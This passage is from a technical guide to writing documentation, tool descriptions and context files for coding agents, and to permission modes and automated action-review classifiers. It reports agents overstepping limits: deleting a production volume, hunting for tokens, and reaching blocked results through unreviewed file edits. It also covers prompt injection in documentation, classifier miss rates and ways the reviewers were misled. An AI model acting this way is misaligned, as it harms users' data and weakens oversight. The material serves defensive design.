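How long each text should be depends partly on when the model receives it. A harness usually sends tool descriptions and context files to the model at every turn, so every sentence costs money even when the task doesn't need it. A reference page takes up no space in the context until the agent fetches it, but the agent needs some indication that the page exists.

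Tool descriptions can take up a lot of a model's context. MCP doesn't specify how much of this material the model should see. According to *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026), existing implementations put full descriptions and tool outputs into the context, which leaves less room for the task. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) analysed 399 pieces of user feedback about MCP. Some users reported that tools failed because their descriptions were too long. Others complained of prompts of about 11,700 text tokens, 40% of which were MCP instructions.

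### Tool descriptions

A model sees a tool's description but not the code behind it, so it may not notice that the description is wrong until a call goes badly. Suppose a platform offers this tool:

```
delete_volume(id)
Deletes a volume.
```

An agent can't tell from this whether the backups go too, or whether anyone can reverse the deletion. A better version would be:

```
delete_volume(volume_id, environment)
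Deletes a volume and cuts off access to its data at once.
The owner can restore it for 48 hours. After that, the data
and its backups are gone.
environment: "staging" or "production". The call fails if the
volume belongs to the other one.
Returns: the volume's name and the date of final deletion.
To get an empty database for a test, use create_branch instead.
```

The last line may prevent the most harm, because an agent often deletes something as a way to get something else, such as a clean place to test a fix. Anthropic's 2025 guide to writing tools for agents recommends explaining a tool as one would to a new colleague, including the background the team takes for granted. It also recommends unambiguous input names, such as `user_id` instead of `user`.

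Many public MCP servers describe their tools poorly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, checked 10,831 servers for 18 kinds of fault. They found repeated tool names on 73% of the servers, incorrect explanations of an input on 3,449, and missing descriptions of what a tool returns on 3,093. They then altered descriptions and measured which tools the models selected. Faults in explaining a tool's purpose had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by inaccuracies (8.8%).

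In another test, the models had to choose between servers that did the same job. In 72% of cases they picked the server whose description met the researchers' standard, against a baseline of 20%. This is good evidence that descriptions influence which tool a model picks, though it doesn't show that the model then uses the tool correctly. Because wording alone can get a server chosen more often, vendors have a reason to exaggerate as well as to write clearly.

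### Error messages

Suppose Ana's agent tries to attach a volume to the staging application and the platform replies:

```
400 Bad Request: invalid volume
```

The agent might conclude that it mistyped the ID, that the volume no longer exists or that its token lacks a permission. Each guess leads to a different next call, and one of them could be to look for a stronger token. The platform knows the actual cause and could return this instead:

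```
{
  "error": "wrong_environment",
  "message": "Volume vol-93 belongs to production, but this
              request names staging. Nothing has changed.",
  "retry": "The same request will fail again.",
  "next_step": "List the staging volumes with
                GET /environments/staging/volumes.
                If none of them fits, ask the user."
}
```

The message now tells the agent what went wrong, that the failed call had no effect, that repeating it won't help, and what it can safely do next. For a temporary fault, the message should state how long to wait and whether the agent can safely repeat the request with the same idempotency key. If the platform has refused a request in order to protect data, the message should direct the agent to a person and leave out any flag that bypasses the refusal.

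How a harness passes on an error can also change what the model does. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the content of the errors the same and varied where the model saw them: in the tool's output, in a note from the harness, or in a new user message. When a temporary error stayed in the tool's output, five of the six open models tested repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Agents can therefore give up on a call that only needed repeating, as well as persist with a hopeless one. These models had 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the much larger models in commercial coding agents may recover better. A platform can't control how a harness delivers its errors, but it can at least include an instruction such as "wait ten seconds and send the same request again" in the error message.

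### The llms.txt file

An agent that fetches an ordinary web page gets menus, advertisements and scripts along with the text. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, proposed that websites publish a short guide for language models in a file called `llms.txt`, with links to plain copies of the important pages. Howard is a co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI. The file uses Markdown, a simple way of marking headings and links in plain text. One for a database platform might begin:

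```
# Example Database Platform

> Hosted databases with branches, backups and an API.

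## Docs

- [Deleting a database](/docs/delete.md): what a deletion
  removes and how to reverse it
- [Access tokens](/docs/tokens.md): how to limit a token to
  one environment
```

The only required part of an `llms.txt` file is the title. The file can stay small because the agent is supposed to find the topic it needs and follow the link. Howard revised the proposal in August 2026. He explains in *Changes* (2026) that people most often asked how an agent looking at a page could find the Markdown copy or the relevant `llms.txt` without guessing. A site can now announce both in the page's code or in the headers sent with it. A site can also have several `llms.txt` files, each covering the pages under its own path.

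The name `llms.txt` resembles `robots.txt`, the file in which a site states what automated visitors may access, but `llms.txt` does not set access rules. Many site owners confuse the two. Common Crawl, which maintains a public archive of the web, found in *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) that over 10% of successful requests for `llms.txt` returned a copy of `robots.txt`. It also found `llms.txt` files that claimed to ban its crawler, but none of the 31 such sites it checked blocked the crawler in `robots.txt`, where a ban would have worked.

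Common Crawl analysed 584,107 files. Software had produced at least two thirds of them from a template, and the website builder Wix accounted for 41%. About half had the full structure that Howard describes, but 23% contained no links, which defeats the purpose of a guide to a site. Some of the best-formed files were useless. Those on the domain company GoDaddy's parked sites all had a title and a summary, but contained only an offer to sell the domain.

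### Whether coding agents fetch llms.txt

Most `llms.txt` files appear to go unread. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) used traffic records for 137,210 domains from Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. It found that 28% of the domains published the file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Common Crawl repeats this finding as "never requested", but the records cover only that month.

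All of the roughly 22,000 requests were for about 1,100 `llms.txt` files. AI agents and the services built for them sent 10.5% of the requests, while the crawlers that fetch pages for AI search sent 1.1%. Claude Code requested the file more often than any AI search crawler or chat assistant. No AI bot requested an `llms.txt` that didn't exist, and Linehan concludes that these bots fetch the file only when a link, an index or a user directs them to it.

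So coding agents fetch it at least sometimes, and more than search crawlers do. How often they fetch it from developer documentation is less clear, because Ahrefs' customers run all kinds of websites and Linehan leaves open whether agents concentrate on documentation pages. Her records may also miss some agents, since she couldn't identify the programs behind 15% of requests. Howard claims in *Changes* that coding agents use the files "reliably", but he gives no figures.

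Redocly, a company that hosts software documentation, reports in *llms.txt is still overhyped* that agents in its logs read the Markdown copies of pages many times more often than the `llms.txt` that links to them. They also use its MCP servers far more than the file. Redocly doesn't publish the numbers, and it sells both the Markdown pages and the servers, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that already has the address of the right page doesn't need a list of pages.

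Agents also differ in whether they ask for Markdown. *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* (Jesus and Morrison, Cloudflare) reports that, as of February 2026, only three of seven agents tested (Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor) requested Markdown by default. Cloudflare therefore gives every documentation page a separate Markdown URL and adds a hidden note to the ordinary version directing agents to it. It also splits its `llms.txt` by product, because an agent can't read a list of more than 5,000 pages at once and has to search it in pieces.

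In Cloudflare's own test, an agent used 31% fewer text tokens and answered questions 66% faster with Cloudflare's documentation than with other companies' sites on average. The sites differed in much more than format, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the Markdown or the shorter lists.

Documentation teams may not notice when agents read their pages. Borysenko (2026), in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, recorded how nine coding agents fetched pages from a live documentation site. An agent typically sent one or two requests, whereas a person might click through several pages, so the usual measures, such as time on a page, are unreliable. A team with limited time should first produce clean Markdown copies and link to them from the ordinary pages. An `llms.txt` is worth having if the platform generates it without extra work.

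### Tests of context files

A context file contains instructions for agents working in one repository, such as which package manager to use and how to run the tests. The most common format is AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 public repositories use. Claude Code reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether these files help agents write correct code. It used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of problems from popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had written context files. Four pairings of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, each attempted the tasks without a context file, with a model-generated one and, in the 12 repositories, with the developers' own.

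Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, but neither change was statistically significant. They raised costs by 20% and 23%, respectively. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4%, with a p-value of 0.21, which means that if the files made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. They raised costs by an average of about 19%.

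The agents did use the files. They ran uv, a package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps to explain the extra cost. But including an overview of the repository, as model companies recommend, didn't help agents reach a file that needed changing in fewer steps.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a smaller test of Claude Code and Codex on three Python repositories. The agents received no context, the full AGENTS.md file, or a set of pages they could open when needed. Over 288 runs, Claude Code passed 53% of the time without context and 56% with either form of it. Codex passed 59% of the time without context, 57% with the full file and 53% with the pages. Khatri found no measurable effect, but he had only 17 tasks and estimated that reliably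 detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take 120 to 200.

He also looked at the failures that came closest to passing. The agents mostly knew the relevant facts about the repository but made design or logic mistakes that a page of conventions would not have prevented.

In one repository, however, the context file included a note that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without context, 2.4 times with the file and 1.7 times with the separate pages. One would expect this kind of benefit from a context file, but the comparison covers only four tasks and isn't statistically significant.

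Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, measured how these files affect an agent's efficiency. They had Codex recreate 124 small changes from ten repositories, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the model produced fell by 17%. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure the agent had made a real attempt, but they did not test whether the code worked.

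The Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains the AGENTS.md format, has published a trial that shows how easily measurements of a context file's effect can mislead. In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent two tasks in one repository. When she ran the harder task once with a twelve-line context file and once without, the file seemed to make the agent 44% slower and 41% more expensive. When she repeated every condition five times and compared the medians, the file improved results on both tasks, by 27% in time on one and by 9 to 10% on the harder one. The foundation promotes the format, so it has an interest in that result, and five runs in one repository are few, but publishing the misleading first result was useful to anyone planning a similar test.

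The most favourable result comes from Vercel, which tested an agent on features of its own web framework, Next.js, that were newer than the model's training data. The agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation and all of them when AGENTS.md contained a compressed index of the documentation. Vercel also supplied the documentation as a skill, a package of instructions that an agent can choose to open. With the skill alone, the pass rate stayed at 53%, evidently because the agent failed to identify when it needed help. The rate rose to 79% when Vercel told the agent to use the skill.

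### Why the results differ

Vercel's result is compatible with those of Khatri and of Gloaguen and colleagues because the files contained different kinds of information. A model can read existing code and was trained on plenty of Python, so a summary of the repository mostly repeats what it can find for itself. But it can't guess how a feature released after its training works, and it has to run the tests to find out that they take 20 minutes.

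The disagreement over cost is harder to explain. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies differed because one tested Codex and the other tested Claude. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested Codex too, and its average cost on the tasks with developers' files rose from $0.38 to $0.54. Lulla and colleagues suspect that the file saved their agent from exploring the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues looked for that benefit and didn't find it.

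Differences in tasks and measures may explain some of the gap. Lulla and colleagues used changes of at most 100 lines and measured time and text produced, while Gloaguen and colleagues measured total cost, including the text the model had to read. Even in Lulla and colleagues' study, the median total token count rose by about 1%. An agent can finish sooner and still cost more if every turn includes a long file.

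Adding more kinds of instruction doesn't reliably help. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (Polandra, Higo and Kula, 2026) tested all 31 combinations of five kinds of instruction, such as a repository overview and testing advice. Agents had to rebuild five small Python libraries from the context file alone. Few people would ask for this, but it is a demanding test of what the file conveys. The best kind of instruction depended on the model, and including all five was not reliably better.

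A sensible context file is therefore short and contains only what the agent would otherwise get wrong. Griffiths suggests watching an agent do a small task and turning each wrong guess into a line of the file. For Ana's repository, the result might be:

```
- Use npm, not pnpm.
- Run `npm test -- <file>` for one file. The full suite takes
  25 minutes, so run it once, at the end.
- Do not edit anything in dist/. The build overwrites it.
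- Staging and production share an API address. Name the
  environment in every request.
```

### Written rules and enforced rules

The last two lines of Ana's file cover things the agent must not get wrong. A context file can't guarantee either of them, because a written rule influences what an agent does but doesn't limit what it can do. Setting that limit requires enforcement outside the model, such as an access token with narrow permissions, a read-only folder or a server that rejects the request.

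*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) tested different wordings of the same rules. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 followed direct instructions 78% of the time and conditional ones, which apply only in stated circumstances, 64% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction made no significant difference. Prohibitions were followed less often than direct instructions with two of the four combinations of agent and model, which matters because most safety rules are prohibitions. With one open model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, compliance was below 1.5% for every wording.

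Real projects show a similar pattern. Voria et al. (2026, *Do They Do as They Are Told?*) checked whether agents' commits (recorded changes to the code) followed the context files in the same repositories. Average compliance was 66% for Copilot and just over 50% for Claude Code and Codex. The difference between agents may come from the projects that use them. Voria et al. think the figures are, if anything, too high, because most of their checks were lenient.

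Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents follow context files well, but they measured this by whether agents used a recommended tool. Using a tool such as uv helps an agent complete its task, while obeying a rule to stop prevents it from doing so. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested this difference with the rules that open-source projects set for AI-written contributions. Some rules add a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, and agents followed these some of the time. Others require the agent to refuse the work or hand it over to a person, and none of the four agents followed these in any run when left to themselves.

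One reason is that the agents opened the file containing the policy in only 12 of 347 runs. But showing them the exact wording of the prohibition barely helped. Three agents still never refused, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused in 10% of runs. The user in this test wanted the contribution, so the agents had to choose between the user and the project. They might give more weight to a rule from the user. But an agent repairing a deployment could face a similar conflict, because its user wants the repair finished and a rule against deleting volumes may block it.

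Even very high compliance is inadequate for irreversible actions. If an agent follows a rule with probability *c* on each occasion, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it breaks the rule at least once in *n* occasions is 1 − *cⁿ*. An agent that obeys 99% of the time therefore has a 63% chance of deleting the wrong thing at least once in 100 opportunities. One lapse is trivial if the rule concerns indentation, but may be disastrous if it concerns a production database.

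A team can go through its context file and ask which rules need something stronger:

| Written rule | Enforced version |
|---|---|
| Do not edit `dist/` | The sandbox makes the folder read-only |
| Use npm, not pnpm | The build fails if it finds pnpm's lock file |
| Do not push to the main branch | The code host rejects direct pushes to it |
| Do not touch production | The agent's token covers only staging |
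| Keep changes small and match the surrounding style | No reliable automatic version |

As the last row shows, written rules are still necessary because a program can't easily check whether a change was larger than it needed to be, though it can check which folder an agent edited. In Griffiths' trial, one line telling the agent to stay within the task reduced the size of its changes by 26%. Her instructions also included a rule protecting certain files, but no agent touched those files even without it.

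Enforced limits may also work better when the agent has read about them. The agents in the study by Davidovich and colleagues had not. A line stating that the token can't reach production is quick to add, and the limit still holds if the agent forgets that line.

Platforms would still need to enforce rules even if agents obeyed instructions perfectly. A rule may not cover a case its writer didn't foresee. PocketOS's agent, for example, had a rule about destructive git commands but deleted a volume. An agent that obeys whatever it reads will also obey an attacker's text. Newer models may well follow instructions more closely, though *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* found that compliance did not rise with the models' capability.

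### False and hostile documentation

Documentation enters the same record as the user's request, and a model can't always distinguish text that has authority from text that doesn't, so errors in documentation lead to errors in an agent's actions. The most common cause is probably that the documentation is out of date. Cloudflare keeps pages about discontinued tools for historical reasons, with a banner warning people not to use the tools. A program that extracts only the text may lose the banner, so an agent may recommend or run the old commands. Cloudflare now redirects AI training crawlers from these pages to current ones, but a platform also needs to state on each Markdown page which version it covers and whether it has been replaced.

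Repeating information in more than one file makes errors more likely. One site in Common Crawl's sample had a section in its `llms.txt` that incorrectly listed which crawlers its `robots.txt` blocked. Tool descriptions and context files can also stop matching the software. It is safer to generate such text from the code or settings it describes, and to test the examples whenever the software changes.

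Hostile text is rarer so far. Common Crawl searched its files for prompt injection and flagged ten cases as serious. Six were false alarms, such as an engineer's articles explaining how language models work. The other four were jokes or demonstrations, including one that told the reader to behave like a dog. A further 102 files contained promotional instructions, such as to always recommend the company's product. The search only matched particular phrases, so it would have missed subtler attempts. Linehan also found a crawler whose name suggests that someone is surveying these files for prompt injection.

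An attacker targeting coding agents would do better to put instructions in package descriptions, bug reports, forum answers or the descriptions of third-party MCP tools than on the front page of a website. Agents read these texts, and strangers can write many of them. A false statement that a command is safe to run in production could do as much harm as an order to run it, and it would be harder for a filter to recognise.

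Some well-intentioned practices make filtering even harder. Cloudflare's hidden note begins "STOP! If you are an AI agent or LLM", and Redocly ends its Markdown pages with a note asking agents to report mistakes. Both requests are harmless, and the notes probably save some agents time. But a harness designed to ignore commands in web pages has to treat them like any other untrusted command. Platforms would do better to use the link headers in Howard's revised proposal, which give agents the same address without a command.

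Linehan advises site owners to treat `llms.txt` like code, with a record of changes, a short list of people who may edit it and an alert when somebody does. This is also good advice for context files and tool descriptions, since anyone who can edit them can influence every agent that reads them. A company that uses outside MCP servers can store the descriptions it has reviewed and have the harness refuse any tool whose description has changed. None of this would protect Ana from a misleading answer on a public forum. If her agent acts on one, the damage depends on what the agent's token permits.

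## Approval prompts and automated checks on actions

A narrow token can keep Ana's agent out of production, but the agent can still take a permitted action at a bad time. For example, an agent with permission to restart staging services might restart one that a colleague is testing. The harness can decide whether to allow each tool call by asking a person, applying a rule written earlier or consulting a second model. It can also skip the check.

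### Permission modes

Claude Code offers six permission modes, which Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation describes:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files and read-only commands | The user decides each time |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and simple file commands in the working directory | The user decides each time |
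| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, plus edits in the working directory | A classifier allows or blocks most of it |
| Don't ask | What Manual mode allows, plus actions that a rule permits | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still lead to a prompt or a refusal |

"Accept edits" lets the agent delete files in the working directory with the `rm` command, although the name suggests that it covers only changes to text.

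Users can add rules that allow an action, block it or force a prompt. A blocking rule applies in every mode, even bypass. Some allow rules are much broader than others. `Bash(npm test)` lets the agent run a project's tests. `Bash(python:*)` is nearly the same as allowing every command, because it lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written to delete files.

### Approval fatigue

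A developer in Manual mode may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and attention declines as the prompts accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Most commands that an agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and a rejection may only be a request for revisions,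 but users evidently read some of what an agent shows them.

Many users also switch the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. About 62% had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

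OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. A sizable minority let Codex run every command beginning with `python`, and one person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without any checks. Constant prompting can therefore protect developers less than occasional prompting, because it leads people to remove important prompts along with the rest.

### The study of 1,053 testers

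To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

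The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and people alone blocked 6, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
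| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could veto a command, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. People blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is six commands, too few to say much about why, but some harmful commands are probably hard for both to detect.

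People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

This is good evidence that routine prompts are weak protection, but it has several limits. Anthropic designed the study and was about to make the classifier its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval could not harm them. An engineer looking at her company's production database may well be more careful. The study also changed only the text of a single prompt, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed a dangerous action from the events around it. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked.

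### How Claude Code's classifier decides

In auto mode, each tool call goes through a fixed order of checks:

1. Claude Code applies the user's rules. It ignores very broad allowing rules, such as the one for all Python programs, for as long as auto mode is on.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit files in the working directory, except for certain protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.
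4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer way to finish the task.

The engineering post describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions that the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but raised the miss rate on dangerous actions.

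The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (other than simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into approving a bad action, and removes tool results so that hostile text on a web page cannot reach the classifier. A separate check scans those results for prompt injection and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

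Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a query or made it up. Anthropic has since filled one such gap by giving the classifier the state of the repository before a git command that could discard unsaved work.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, force pushes and the destruction of files that existed before the session. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite. "You can force-push" is not specific enough. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

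A user can also add a restriction in conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier then blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction. However, it rereads the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long session to save space. Shortening the session doesn't affect a blocking rule in the settings.

After three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user. A run started by a script may have nobody to ask, in which case the action stays blocked and the agent carries on with other work.

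The PocketOS agent ran in Cursor, so these checks didn't apply to it, but its actions are a useful test of the rules. Its search through files for a token might have escaped review, since simple lookups skip the classifier. The default rules also allow an agent to send a credential to the service it belongs to. But they block an agent from deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. The `volumeDelete` request fits that description, so the classifier could have blocked it without evidence that the volume was in production.

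### How much the classifier misses

Anthropic's first published test on real dangerous actions used 52 cases from its own staff's sessions in which an agent had gone further than the employee wanted. The classifier allowed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside.

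In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

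To study ordinary use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The accounts had all agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious unrequested harm, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

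This comparison is weaker than it looks because nobody assigned the modes at random. People may choose Manual mode for riskier work, which would produce the same gap even if auto mode made no difference. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo retested it with attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The classifier now stopped about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously stopped. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used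 to improve it, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence of progress.

### The independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported a much worse result. It tested auto mode on 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Among the 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those it should have stopped.

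Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes the test design in more detail. The four kinds of task were cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. For each, the prompts varied in how exactly the user named the target, how many objects an action could affect, and whether the environment was development or shared. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and people checked its judgements. Auto mode stopped 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115.

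Part of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that the classifier never received. When a command-line tool was missing, agents often got the same effect by editing a file, and auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project. Such edits made up 36.8% of all actions. The classifier reviewed 160 actions and missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones among them, which is 64 misses by the published counts. The other 51 misses were therefore file edits.

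Most of the gap remains after removing the edits, and the choice of cases explains it better. An employee had refused, or someone had later flagged, each of Anthropic's 52 actions, so each had already struck somebody as wrong. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. If a user asks an agent to remove the old branches for a ticket, and one of the matching branches belongs to a colleague, the command to delete that branch looks just like the permitted ones. Anthropic attributes its misses to the classifier mistaking a general request for consent to a particular action, which would lead to poor results on such cases.

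Ji and colleagues say that their figure reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's. Neither figure is the miss rate a team should expect, because that rate depends on how often its people give vague instructions. The classifier seems good at recognising commands that are dangerous in almost any setting but poor at telling whose branch or job a command affects.

The classifier missed 94.4% of unauthorised actions that affected a single object and 77.6% of those that affected the widest group, so it is most likely to allow mistakes such as deleting one wrong database. It also blocked 9.2% of permitted actions in low-risk environments and 34.8% in shared, high-risk ones, where a team that relied on it would get many false alarms as well as many misses.

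The test used an early version with an older model, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the rules. According to its documentation in November 2026, however, ordinary edits in the working directory were still exempt. A team can partly offset this exemption by keeping files that control live systems outside the agent's working directory.

### Automated review as the default

Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three plans the following week. By 12 November, the third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) listed auto mode as the starting mode for interactive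 sessions on every plan.

People who had already chosen another mode mostly keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole company. Sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US law on health data, start in Manual mode, and so do scripted runs. In a scripted run, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

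This default's effect on safety depends on what the user did before. It clearly improves safety for the quarter of sessions that began with no checks. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that it is arguably a step backwards for users who read every prompt carefully, and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves. Claude Code's sandbox is off unless the user turns it on, so a user who accepts all the defaults has a fallible classifier with no enforced boundary behind it.

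In OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, Codex runs most commands in its sandbox without review, and a separate agent judges only the requests to go outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. In Manual mode, Codex would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and rejected 7. After those rejections, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

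Auto-review stopped 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, and 99.3% of prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or stealing data. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when attacks that deleted or altered data were included, though OpenAI says the extra misses were mostly not serious. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI advises against treating it as a guarantee.

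OpenAI states in its documentation that Auto-review doesn't run for actions that the sandbox already allows, so it cannot catch mistakes made within those limits. For example, an agent may empty its own project folder without triggering a review.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's Auto-review on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Auto mode contributed little to this result, since only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no checks. The test provides better evidence of the value of Auto-review, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol without it. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the results.

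### Settings that users cannot see or change

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) concludes that most commercial agents offer people a poor choice between constant prompts and a reviewer they can't inspect. Michael and Roesner studied 21 proposed permission systems and, in May and June 2026, tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The 21 proposals have three main aims. Twelve try to save users effort, for instance by letting them describe permissions in plain language. Eleven express permissions in a formal notation that leaves no room for interpretation. Twelve enforce permissions through ordinary software or a person's decision, so that the result doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieves all three aims. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, though most of the commercial agents do.

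Some commercial agents' settings didn't do what their names suggested. The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with the tool set to "Needs approval", and users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval to do so.

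Codex did better because its Auto-review setting was visible and off by default. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so a user couldn't choose automatic review for web requests and still approve deletions personally. These products change quickly, so some of the faults may be gone. A company can easily repeat the test by setting a permission to "ask", having the agent use it, and seeing whether a prompt appears.

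### How practitioners decide

Developers say they read prompts selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent.

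These answers are self-reported, and the tester study suggests that people may overestimate how careful they are. The survey is more useful for showing which requests get people's attention. Of the respondents, 76.6% say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. Almost all are more willing to grant read-only access. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%), but only 23.4% would never allow deletion.

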